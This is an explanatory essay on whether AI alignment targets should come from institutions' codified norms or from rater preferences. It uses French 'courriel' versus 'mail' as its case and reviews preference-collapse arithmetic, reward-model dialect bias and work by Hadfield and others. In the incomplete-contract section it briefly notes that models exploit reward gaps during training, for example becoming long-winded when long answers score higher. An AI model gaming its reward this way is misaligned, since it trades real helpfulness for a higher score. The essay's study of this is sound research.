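# Aligning AI models to norms that institutions codify instead of individual preferences

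## Codified norms, usage and preferences

Aligning an AI model means training it to behave as it should. The standard developers use to train and judge its behaviour is called the alignment target. For most language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, much of the target comes from individual preferences. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred answers. But many institutions also publish norms for how things ought to be done, and developers could take the target from those. Language academies, spelling councils and terminology boards have long issued such norms, while speakers went on choosing words for themselves. Their history is therefore useful for studying what happens when an institution and individuals disagree.

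When a French speaker asks an assistant to write a message telling a colleague that the contract went out by "email", the assistant has to choose a word for it. Many French people write *mail* or *e-mail*, but the official term in France is *courriel*, a blend of *courrier* (post) and *électronique*. What this user wants, what paid raters prefer, what most people write and what an official body prescribes are all relevant to the choice, and any of them may differ from the others.

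The user may have typed "email" out of habit rather than to request that word. Some people do have a considered preference, such as the French blogger Bortzmeyer (2009), who rejects *courriel* because it draws attention to the medium rather than the message. He also notes that public tenders in France must use the official term, so a user drafting one needs *courriel* even if they typed "email". People may also approve of a word without using it. In *Courriel ou email?*, Girard, Pouliot and Duval (2021) interviewed 32 Quebec speakers, who endorsed official terms far more often than they used them when describing pictures.

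Raters are people a developer pays to compare answers. They are usually not the user and may not come from the user's country. Raters in Montreal and Paris could easily mark the same sentence differently.

Common usage also depends on where one looks. Vincent (2014), in *Organismes d'officialisation, dictionnaires et médias*, searched a large newspaper database and found that *courriel* had no serious rival in the Quebec press. In the French press, the English forms were more common, but only when she counted *e-mail* and *mail* together. Usage is looser in offices than in newspapers, which have editors. In a survey by Toluna Harris for the French culture ministry, seven in ten working people said they hear or use foreign words in their daily work.

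France's terminology commission recommends *courriel*, *courrier électronique* and *message électronique*, according to a copy of its entry *courriel* from the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), Quebec's language office. In its own entry, the OQLF prefers the same three terms and advises against *email* and *mail*, saying they fit badly into the French language system and compete with well-formed French words already in use.

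### How a model comes to prefer a word

A language model begins with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, none of it marked as correct French, and have the model repeatedly guess the next word or piece of a word. After each round, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable.

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that a language model always represents some variety of language. A variety, in their sense, is the population of texts that people of a certain background produce in certain settings over a certain period. The model therefore learns the usage of whoever wrote its training texts. If those texts use *mail* more often than *courriel*, the model will tend to do the same, but it can also learn that *courriel* is more likely after the opening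 lines of a letter from a Quebec ministry. The official recommendation is probably in the training texts too, since term databases and government gazettes are online, but pretraining gives it no special standing among billions of other texts.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers tune it further, often starting with examples of instructions and good replies. They then use preference training, in which the model generates two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as raters would. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular variant, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

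Raters in this process usually judge whole answers, including tone, length and accuracy, and may never notice which word an answer uses for email. Small preferences could still add up, and Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, and had each write the rest. The later version used the verb "underscore" about 125 times per million words, compared with about 4 for the earlier one.

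The two versions differ in other respects, including instruction tuning, so comparing them could not show that raters caused the change. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between paired abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the later model overused. After the researchers excluded careless participants, about 4,000 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the abstract with more of those words. This small but real preference makes raters a plausible cause of the overuse, but it does not show how much of a thirtyfold increase they explain.

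Juzek and Ward point out that raters and users may expect different words, and a model can suit one group and irritate the other. Tastes also change. The experiments in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggest that people may already treat "delve" differently from other words that chatbots overuse, perhaps because they have learned to associate it with chatbots.

The user's wishes influence the model mainly during use, through the request and any standing instructions, and sometimes earlier, if the developer collects ratings from users. After pretraining, the official body has no direct way to influence the model. Its norm affects the model if raters happened to learn it at school, if the developer instructs them to reward it in its guidelines, or if someone deliberately includes it in the model's training or instructions.

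### Who codifies norms

A codified norm is a rule or preferred form that a recognised body has written down and published. Even a habit that every newspaper shares is only usage until such a body adopts it. Commercial dictionaries are a borderline case. The editors of the *Petit Robert*, whom Vincent quotes, described their job as observing the language, not legislating for it. Their dictionary labels the golf term *par* an anglicism, its label for criticised borrowings, but uses *par* to define another golf term. It reports official recommendations, but gives a word a full entry only if the word circulates enough.

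Four kinds of body do codify:

- Academies look after a language as a whole. The Académie française, which dates from 1635, publishes a dictionary, usage advice and terminology, and private speakers are free to ignore all of it.
- Spelling councils publish rules and word lists. Those of the Council for German Orthography bind schools and public offices but not private writers.
- State terminology commissions publish official terms for technical and administrative fields, and these mainly bind the state's own staff.
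- Scientific naming committees publish names for the things that a field studies. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, for example, approves a symbol for each human gene. No law makes researchers use it, but journals and databases commonly ask for it.

The French terminology commission, the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, matters most for the email case. It has recommended nearly 9,500 terms since 1972, according to DGLFLF (2024), a publication of the culture ministry office that runs the commission's secretariat. The terms appear in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette. Public servants of the French state must use them, but they are optional for everyone else.

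Quebec grades its terms more finely than France does, and its labels can mislead anyone turning these lists into training data. Vincent explains that a term France "recommends" is compulsory in the French administration, while one that Quebec "recommends" is only encouraged. Quebec's compulsory grade is "standardised", which covers government documents and approved schoolbooks. Most of Quebec's French replacements for English words have no official grade and are only proposals from the OQLF. Vincent counts *courriel* among these proposals, but the OQLF entry records a 1998 official notice in Quebec's gazette that presented it as a synonym of *courrier électronique*. A developer who merged all these terms into a single list of "official French" would give some of them more authority than the institutions that issued them claimed.

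### Coordination and value judgements

Some norms mainly help people coordinate. The choice of symbol for a gene matters little, but two laboratories that write about the same gene need to use the same symbol, or a search will miss papers. Most spelling works the same way. Someone who preferred the rejected variant has to relearn a habit but loses little else.

Other norms carry a judgement about what is good. In 1962 President de Gaulle called for a ban on foreign terms wherever a French word could be used, and he thought one always could. The preface to DGLFLF's *Rapport annuel d'activité en 2024* (2025) still quotes him. The linguist Julia (2022) sees a protectionist, conservative and even purist ideology in alarm about English words.

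Specialists in France disagree about *courriel*. Vincent, in *Perception dans les journaux français de la lutte québécoise aux anglicismes*, collected press comments from twelve of them on Quebec's coinages for the internet, and ten were favourable. The linguist Claude Hagège urged readers to adopt *courriel*. The novelist Didier Decoin said he always says *mail* and that Quebec purism sometimes annoys him. The question matters more in Quebec, because about seven million French speakers live there beside more than 300 million English speakers, and English was for a long time the language of the conqueror.

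France recommends three terms for email, including *courriel*, and all three are built from French words. A body that only wanted to coordinate usage would have picked one term, and *mail* would have been a strong candidate. Terminologists working on other languages have chosen differently. The OQLF prints lists of their terms beside its own entry. The Spanish list includes *email* next to *correo electrónico*, and the Italian list includes *e-mail* and *mail* along with *posta elettronica*. So keeping the English word out was a decision, and a person can understand that decision and still reject it.

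Gendered forms are even more contentious. The Robert dictionaries have adopted *iel*, a pronoun that avoids the choice between *il* (he) and *elle* (she), but the Académie française does not accept it. Some readers will take whichever form a model uses by default as a political statement.

The same body can issue both sorts of norm. The French commission's terms include *ARN messager* for messenger RNA, which few people will dispute, and *culture de l'effacement* for cancel culture, which they might. Alignment therefore requires judging the individual norm as well as the general trustworthiness of the body that issued it. Following the official gene symbol imposes almost nothing on the user, whereas a model that replaces the user's *mail* with *courriel* is carrying out a language policy that the user may never have agreed to.

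### Language as a test case

Language has some practical advantages for studying institutional targets. The rules are public and often dated, so researchers can compare texts from before and after a rule appeared, such as the French recommendation of *courriel* on 20 June 2003. The record is long, and researchers can count signs of compliance, which is harder to do for most norms about good conduct. Outsiders can even check whether the state follows its own rules. In *Question écrite n° 103620*, the French deputy Bourg-Broc complained to the minister for foreign trade that Ubifrance, a public agency, seemed to be avoiding the official email terms on its websites.

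Usage is hard to count accurately, though. Vincent could not get usable figures for the English loan *chat* because it is spelled like the French word for cat. Her database also counted a news agency story once for every paper that carried it. When she searched the French press for *diffusion pour baladeur*, the official replacement for "podcasting", she found one occurrence, in an article announcing that the term had just become official. The journalist was writing about the term, not using it. Anyone who scores a model's output by searching for official terms will run into the same problem.

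The larger worry is that lessons from vocabulary may not carry over to other norms. The stakes in word choice are mostly low, since a colleague who reads *mail* where the commission wanted *courriel* still knows it means email. If a model departs from a dosing guideline or a building code, someone may get hurt. Letting people follow an institution's published norms when they like works tolerably for words but could be reckless there. Compliance is also easier to check for words. A program can search for *courriel*, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether advice was prudent.

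Usage also has an authority in language that it lacks in many other fields. If nearly all French speakers settle on *mail*, one can reasonably argue that *mail* has become French, regardless of what the gazette printed in 2003. In medicine, by contrast, an unsafe dose would remain unsafe even if nearly all doctors prescribed it. Grieve and colleagues, who otherwise want models to reflect how a society uses language, acknowledge a similar limit to relying on usage. A model trained on a socially balanced sample of English could still produce racist text, because some English texts are racist. They suggest giving some groups' language more weight in training, which requires someone to choose the groups.

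## What preference training does when raters disagree with the standard

Suppose a model writes *courriel* in 80% of its French messages and *mail* in the other 20%. Its developer shows raters pairs of messages that differ only in this word, and 60% of the raters pick *mail*. Depending on one training setting, the trained model could write *mail* 27% or 94% of the time, rather than the 60% that would match the raters' choices.

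### From choices to scores

The reward model has to turn raters' choices into scores. Developers commonly assume that the two are related by the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in this form:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp means raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. Only the gap between the scores matters, because adding the same number to both leaves P unchanged. If a share q of raters picks *mail*, setting P equal to q gives the gap:

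r(*mail*) − r(*courriel*) = ln(q / (1 − q))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. When q is 60%, q / (1 − q) is 1.5, so the gap is about 0.41. When raters split evenly, the gap is zero. The scores contain no information about why raters chose as they did or which word is official.

### From scores to words

A developer who trained the model only to earn the highest score would end up with a model that always writes *mail*. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out, even a 51% majority would be enough. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the version that existed before preference training. The reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the language model close to that. Training then tries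 to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages this over the answers that the trained model gives. The number β (beta) sets how much the distance counts. To find the best solution, one differentiates this expression with respect to each answer's probability and sets the result to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation, which ends here:

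p_new(answer) ∝ p_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

In this formula p_ref is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, p_new is the probability after training, and r is the answer's score. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. With only two words to choose from, both formulas combine into a simple rule about odds:

new odds of *mail* = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

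The old odds of *mail* are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 1, training multiplies them once by the raters' odds of 1.5, which gives new odds of 0.375 and a share of about 27% for *mail*. With β = 0.1, training multiplies them by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 57.7. The new odds are then about 14.4, and the share is about 94%. Neither value of β is unusual, as Xiao and colleagues used both in their experiments.

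The same calculation for other splits among raters gives:

| Raters who pick *mail* | Share of *mail* after training, β = 1 | Share of *mail* after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |
| 90% | 69% | nearly 100% |

With a weak penalty, a slim majority of raters can make a model almost stop following a standard. In the 60% row, *courriel* drops from 80% of messages to 6%, although 40% of the raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a similar narrowing when the reward is pass or fail and β is small.

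A majority can form even when few raters care about the word. If nine raters in ten never notice it and choose at random, while the tenth always picks *mail*, raters choose *mail* 55% of the time. This is the 55% row, where with β = 0.1 the model switches to using *mail* most of the time.

If no rater notices the word, the split is 50–50 and training doesn't change how often the model uses it. An official term that few people use, and that the starting model uses 1% of the time, will therefore stay at 1% unless the developer adds a separate reward for it. Even if 60% of raters favoured the term, its use would rise only to 1.5% with β = 1, or to 37% with β = 0.1.

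Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that the trained model's frequencies match the raters' split. In two small models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Under this method, the model would use *mail* 60% of the time. This is fairer to the minority of raters but would hardly satisfy a terminology commission, because a ministry that wants one term in all its letters would get two.

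The formula simplifies real training. Developers often stop before reaching the best solution, and raters compare whole answers that differ in many ways at once. Even trained raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite rates of 23% and 37% from two well-known projects. The arithmetic also applies to Direct Preference Optimization, which aims at the same solution.

### Reward models and African American Language

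If raters' choices or developers' methods of collecting them disadvantage some kind of writing, the reward model's scores should show it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It compared AAL with White Mainstream English, its term for standard American English, which no academy prescribes.

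The researchers took 1,843 test items, each containing a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They rewrote the items in AAL with software that applies grammar and spelling rules, for instance turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" On the rewritten items, the reward models identified the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

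Mire and colleagues also compared how reward models scored the same answers in both varieties. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 is usually considered large). The mainstream answers scored higher even when the prompt was in AAL. Training on these scores would therefore push a model to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

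The rewriting may account for part of this. AAL-speaking students who had reviewed the spelling rules in earlier work rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might give clumsy text a lower score in any variety. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear difference. But most of those texts were tweets, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, which is not how reward models normally work. The bias in the main test is clear, but how large it would be for AAL as people write it is uncertain.

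A low score also doesn't prove that raters disliked African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train these reward models, so raters may rarely have had the chance to reject it.

### Words that appear after pretraining

To identify the habits that come from later training, one has to exclude those the model already had. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) designed a measure for this, the Triangulated Preference Shift, in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*. They took 42,000 medical abstracts from the decade before ChatGPT's release and gave the first half of each to models from six families. Each family had a base model, which was only pretrained, and an instruct model, which was also trained on example replies and human preferences.

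For every word, the researchers calculated how often it appeared in short passages of equal length from the original human text (H), the base model's text (B) and the instruct model's text (I). Each word's score is:

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

The first part is positive only if the instruct model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The second part subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human passages, 3% of base passages and 8% of instruct passages. The instruct model exceeds people by 6 points and the base model by 5, so the first part is 5, the smaller of the two. The second part is 1, and the score is 4 points. If the base model had also used the word in 8% of passages, the score would be −6, and pretraining would be the likelier source of the overuse.

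The highest-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", along with plain ones like "this" and "to". When the researchers combined the scores across whole collections of text, the instruct models scored higher than their base models in all six families. The ratio ranged from 1.19 for Llama 3.1 to 1.73 for Falcon 3. Most of the instruct models also moved towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance", which tend to sound more formal in English. Ming and colleagues cautiously suggest that this could be a shift towards a language of prestige.

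Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning, because both happen between the base and instruct versions. The model's use of "furthermore" may come as much from the people who wrote the example replies as from the raters.

### Raters' tastes, instructions or pretraining

The word "delve" has attracted the most theories. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* examines possible causes for it and 20 other words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts. ChatGPT used these words far more often than they appear in scientific papers, news or Wikipedia, which counts against pretraining as the main cause. The words were also not especially common in any national variety of English that the researchers checked. This is evidence against the popular theory that raters in Africa had passed on words from their own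 English, particularly Nigerian English. These checks are indirect because OpenAI has not published its training data, and the samples of national varieties were small.

Better evidence that later training plays a role came from two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones for the base version, but clearly more predictable for the chat version, which had been through later training. Yet when 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words, they showed no significant preference overall and tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve".

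In their larger follow-up, Juzek and Ward did find a preference for abstracts with more of the overused words, which received 52.4% of choices. But the preference depended on the word. These abstracts received only 46.6% of choices when they contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when they did not.

Even a majority of 52.4% would multiply the odds by 2.6 at β = 0.1. For that majority alone to produce a thirtyfold rise like that of "underscore", β would have to be about 0.03. These estimates are rough because participants judged whole abstracts containing many such words.

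Ratings may also not reflect raters' tastes. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text might use certain words as a quick sign of quality. The same people could find those words irritating in their own reading. The experiment may have understated this effect because it excluded participants who rushed or failed attention checks, and paid raters under time pressure may behave more like those participants.

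Developers can investigate such habits directly, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare published example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the mentions came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses. A reward meant to encourage that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. The main cause was the developer's own idea of good style, built into a reward, though nobody at OpenAI had intended to encourage the word.

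For most other habits, the causes are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research which found that raters favour answers the base model already rates as likely, even when both answers are equally correct. If *mail* is the more common word in the pretraining text, it may start with a higher probability and then gain more because raters find it familiar. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) similarly attributes chatbots' fondness for "not X, but Y" to web marketing copy and, probably more, to raters, but presents this as an inference.

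Together, the studies are good evidence that training after pretraining changes which words models use. They don't establish how much of the change comes from raters' tastes, and the goblin example shows that a habit can arise without those tastes.

### A norm that no institution chose

Preference training can favour official standards, because ratings reflect the language people judge to be good, which may differ from the language they use. Girard and colleagues' Quebec speakers, for example, endorsed official terms more than they used them. Raters like these would move a model towards official terms such as *courriel*.

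Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a comparable gap outside language. They tested how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining and other repeated games. The base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The aligned models did better on one-off games and simple lotteries, where textbook theory describes people's behaviour fairly well. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment moves models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from what people do. Games are very different from vocabulary, but the result is a reason not to assume that raters will always prefer common usage.

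Whichever way the raters lean, their choices help set the model's default, which applies to everyone who doesn't ask for something else. In practice this default is a language norm, and some of it may even spread into human speech. But nobody has codified it, so a user who wonders why an assistant writes "crucial" so often, or answers African American Language (AAL) in mainstream English, has no published rule to consult or commission to petition.

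The best defence of preference training is that it tracks what readers find useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In his example, a large base model completes the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with full post-training answers in two sentences and stops. Raters can recognise that this answer is better even though no academy has a rule about it.

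Without preference training, the model's norm would simply be the usage in its pretraining text, including its mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

This defence works best when readers can tell from the answer itself whether it serves them. A rater comparing *mail* with *courriel* can judge which sounds more natural, but may be unable to tell that the message belongs to a public tender and so needs the official term. Mainstream English may suit some AAL speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But a developer would have to ask AAL speakers what they prefer, because other people's ratings are a poor substitute.

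## The argument for taking alignment targets from institutions

Alignment researchers often speak of human values but usually measure preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that most never define values and use preferences in their place. The case for institutions begins with doubts about this substitution, because a developer would have little reason to consult an institution if preferences were an adequate substitute for values.

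### From preferences to roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference is formally just a ranking of options and contains no reasons. On their account, people form preferences by judging the options against several values and weighing those judgements together. Two French speakers might both prefer *mail* to *courriel*, one because it is shorter and the other because she expects her reader to find *courriel* stuffy. If the reader turns out to work at Quebec's language office, the second speaker will probably switch and the first will not. A model that has learned only their choices cannot predict this difference.

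Preferences can also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two options but also not think them equally good. A reward model cannot represent this, because it gives each answer a single number, so any two answers are either ranked or tied.

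Other preferences are clear but make poor targets. People adapt their wants to oppressive conditions and addictive products, and an angry person may want help hurting someone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, even if its passenger wants to go faster. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant by admitting uncertainty about what the user values, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm other people. It still has to learn the user's preferences, but it treats them as information it needs for the job.

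They add that preference training already works partly like this. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom which one they personally prefer, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. The wording of the question could matter a good deal for *courriel*, since a rater who prefers *mail* may still say that *courriel* is better French for a ministry's letter.

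Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the standard for each role. Reasonable people disagree about norms, and no accepted theory settles their disagreements. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that the norms built into an AI system could therefore give some people illegitimate authority over others. Negotiation is meant to prevent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and they think a limited set of constraints is easier for a model to learn than everybody's preferences.

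Where people have not agreed on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This is a weak point, because a developer who works out alone what the parties would have accepted has much the same power that negotiation was supposed to take away.

They also accept that matching people's preferences works well enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. Choosing a word for email in a private note looks like such a task. The argument is stronger for a model's default, which applies to millions of people in settings that no rater saw.

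### How human groups align their members

Gillian Hadfield, who trained as an economist and taught law for decades, starts from human history. Her basic case in *Alignment is social* (Hadfield 2025), a talk to AI safety researchers, is a small group in which one person collects water and another collects berries. Each can specialise only if they are confident of getting a share of what the other brings back. That confidence depends on rules, for instance that everybody in camp eats and that the group criticises or expels people who never contribute.

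Private opinions about fairness cannot provide this confidence, because people need to predict how others will judge them. Groups therefore developed ways to settle which conduct is acceptable, first through talk around the fire, later through elders, and eventually through courts and legislatures. Hadfield calls all of these institutions, including the informal ones. They align people by giving them a shared classification of conduct, which people can act on while still wanting different things. Hadfield thinks an AI system that joins human groups should align with the same classification.

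To do this, an AI system needs what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept, especially by watching what they punish. Hadfield prefers this to giving the system a list of norms, because norms change, as those for wearing masks kept doing during the Covid pandemic. When a listener suggested that preference training could extract the norms from people's heads, Hadfield agreed that people carry a mental model of their institutions. But a developer who copies that mental model once captures the norms only as they are at that time, so the AI system still has to keep watching.

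Hadfield and colleagues study "silly rules", which are arbitrary and do not directly affect anyone's welfare, but help to maintain a group's system of norms. Many spelling rules fit this description. A newcomer can guess that a group has some rule about sharing food, but cannot deduce from general principles that French speakers double the *r* in *courriel*, and has to observe the rule or look it up.

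In Hadfield's simulations, software agents can look up a norm in an authoritative source, called an altar. The altar has authority only because every agent knows that the others consult it too. This is a demanding test for a norm-setting body. The French terminology commission probably passes it inside a ministry, where a colleague may correct *mail* in a draft decree, but probably not among friends, since few people would think to check a text message against the *Journal officiel*.

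### Alignment as an incomplete contract

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal hires an agent to act on their behalf, and a contract sets rewards for what the agent does. Here the principal is the developer or the user, and the agent is the language model. A complete contract would fix the right reward for every possible prompt and answer. Nobody can write one, and the model learns to exploit the gaps during training. For example, if the reward for "helpful" answers happens to be higher for long ones, the model becomes long-winded.

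Contracts between people have gaps too. Hadfield describes a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room and finds a vase in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, expecting that breaking it would mean paying damages, losing the job or looking like an idiot. A robot trained only with a reward for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker uses law and social norms to fill the gap in the contract, and Stanczak and colleagues want language models to do something similar.

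One proposal divides the possible sources of help into three kinds. Social norms might stop a model from recommending a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. Economics offers ways to share benefits fairly between groups of users. Contract law and political institutions provide documentation, regulation and written principles. A request to "write to my colleague about the contract" is incomplete because it doesn't specify email, but workplace conventions could supply that detail.

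Stanczak and colleagues warn against taking the metaphor too far. It suggests a deal between two well-defined parties and draws attention away from who wrote the terms, so they want affected communities to help set alignment targets. Their paper proposes a research programme and deliberately leaves the technical methods open. It gives a reason to look to institutions, but no evidence yet that doing so produces better models.

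### The steps from institutions to official texts

None of these researchers tells developers to obey whatever a recognised body publishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require agreement, and Stanczak and colleagues want the public to take part. Hadfield criticises constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its answers using a written list of principles, for relying on documents. Human constitutions contain open phrases such as "due process", which Hadfield argues make little sense without courts to settle what they require.

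A developer who wants to get from these arguments to a codified norm has to establish four further things:

- Somebody has codified the relevant standard. Much of what makes a good assistant, such as tact or knowing when to ask a question, appears in no official text.
- The body that codified it has some claim to decide for the people it affects.
- People in the relevant setting treat the published form as the standard.
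- The norm covers the occasion.

A letter from a French ministry meets all four conditions for using *courriel*. A private message fails at least the last condition, because the French norm lets private writers choose their own term. To follow a codified norm, a model must account for where the norm applies as well as what it requires.

### Written rules leave discretion

Even a rule with a clear scope needs someone to apply it, and that person's judgement may affect the outcome more than the rule does. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies this judgement in the rating of AI answers. It defines alignment discretion as the latitude that raters, whether people or software, have in deciding which answer better follows a set of principles.

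They first ask which of two answers each principle favours. This has three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours one answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Suppose the principles are "use official terms", "keep the user's wording" and "be clear", and the two answers differ only in whether they use *courriel* or *mail*. If the user typed *courriel*, there is consensus, since the first two principles favour it and both words are equally clear. If the user typed *mail*, the first two principles conflict. If the answers differ only in a comma, all three principles may be indifferent.

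Consensus leaves no room for discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice arbitrary when it goes against the consensus. They measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus cases in which this happens. For conflicts, they calculate how often a rater sides with one principle over another. If "use official terms" and "keep the user's wording" conflict in 50 pairs and the rater follows the official term in 20, the "supremacy" of "use official terms" over "keep the user's wording" is 40%. They combine these figures into a ranking of principles, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. The "discrepancy" between two raters is the share of principle pairs that they rank in opposite order.

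Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public sets of safety ratings, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from the earlier Collective Constitutional AI project and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. But when they agreed, human raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU data.

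These figures are uncertain because GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. Anthropic had also largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so 28.9% is the rate at which they departed from the 21 principles without having seen them. Some of those choices may reflect good reasons that the list left out.

On Anthropic's data, two reward models that the researchers trained on the human choices ranked the principles fairly similarly to the raters, with discrepancies of 14.3% and 20.5%. The language models trained with those reward models had much larger discrepancies, 71.2% for a version of Llama 3 and 43.9% for a version of Mistral, which were slightly worse than before the training. Even if raters apply a norm with good judgement, the final model may not acquire that judgement.

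This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a published rule to determine how a model behaves, but it is not a reason to go back to preferences alone. Raters without written principles have even more discretion, and nobody can see how they use it. With written principles, people can at least count the conflicts and the departures. Legal systems have long accepted that judges need discretion, and they control it by requiring reasons, following precedent and allowing appeals. Buyl and colleagues want comparable checks for alignment.

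The amount of discretion also depends on the kind of norm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or do not, from principles, which have to be weighed against one another. "Avoid harm" is a principle. "Public servants use the official term" is much closer to a rule, and most of the discretion it leaves is about whether it applies, for instance to a quotation, a product name or an informal draft. A model will still face some hard cases with this norm, but fewer than with "avoid harm".

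### What an institution writes and what it does

Institutions may also use their discretion in ways that nobody could predict from their texts. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time but does not specify how many years are too many, or how much a delay counts compared with the lack of a lawyer. The European Court of Human Rights has settled these questions case by case. A developer could therefore align a model with either the article or the court's practice, and the results might differ.

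Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured how closely language models match the court's practice. They took 1,000 Article 6 decisions, half of which found a violation, and used GPT-5.4-mini to record 45 yes-or-no features of each case, such as problems with delay, legal counsel or the tribunal. They then fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each of ten language models' decisions on the same cases. Each regression gives every feature a weight based on how strongly it is associated with one result.

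This produced a list of 45 weights for the court and another for each model. Weller and Barkett compared the lists by their cosine similarity:

cosine = (sum of court weight × model weight) / (length of court's list × length of model's list)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A cosine of 1 means the weights have the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. Suppose there were only two features, and the court gave delay a weight of 2 and lack of counsel a weight of 1, while a model gave them weights of 1 and 2. The top of the fraction would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, each list would have a length of √5, and the cosine would be 4/5, or 0.8. A model with weights of 4 and 2 would have a cosine of 1, because only the proportions matter.

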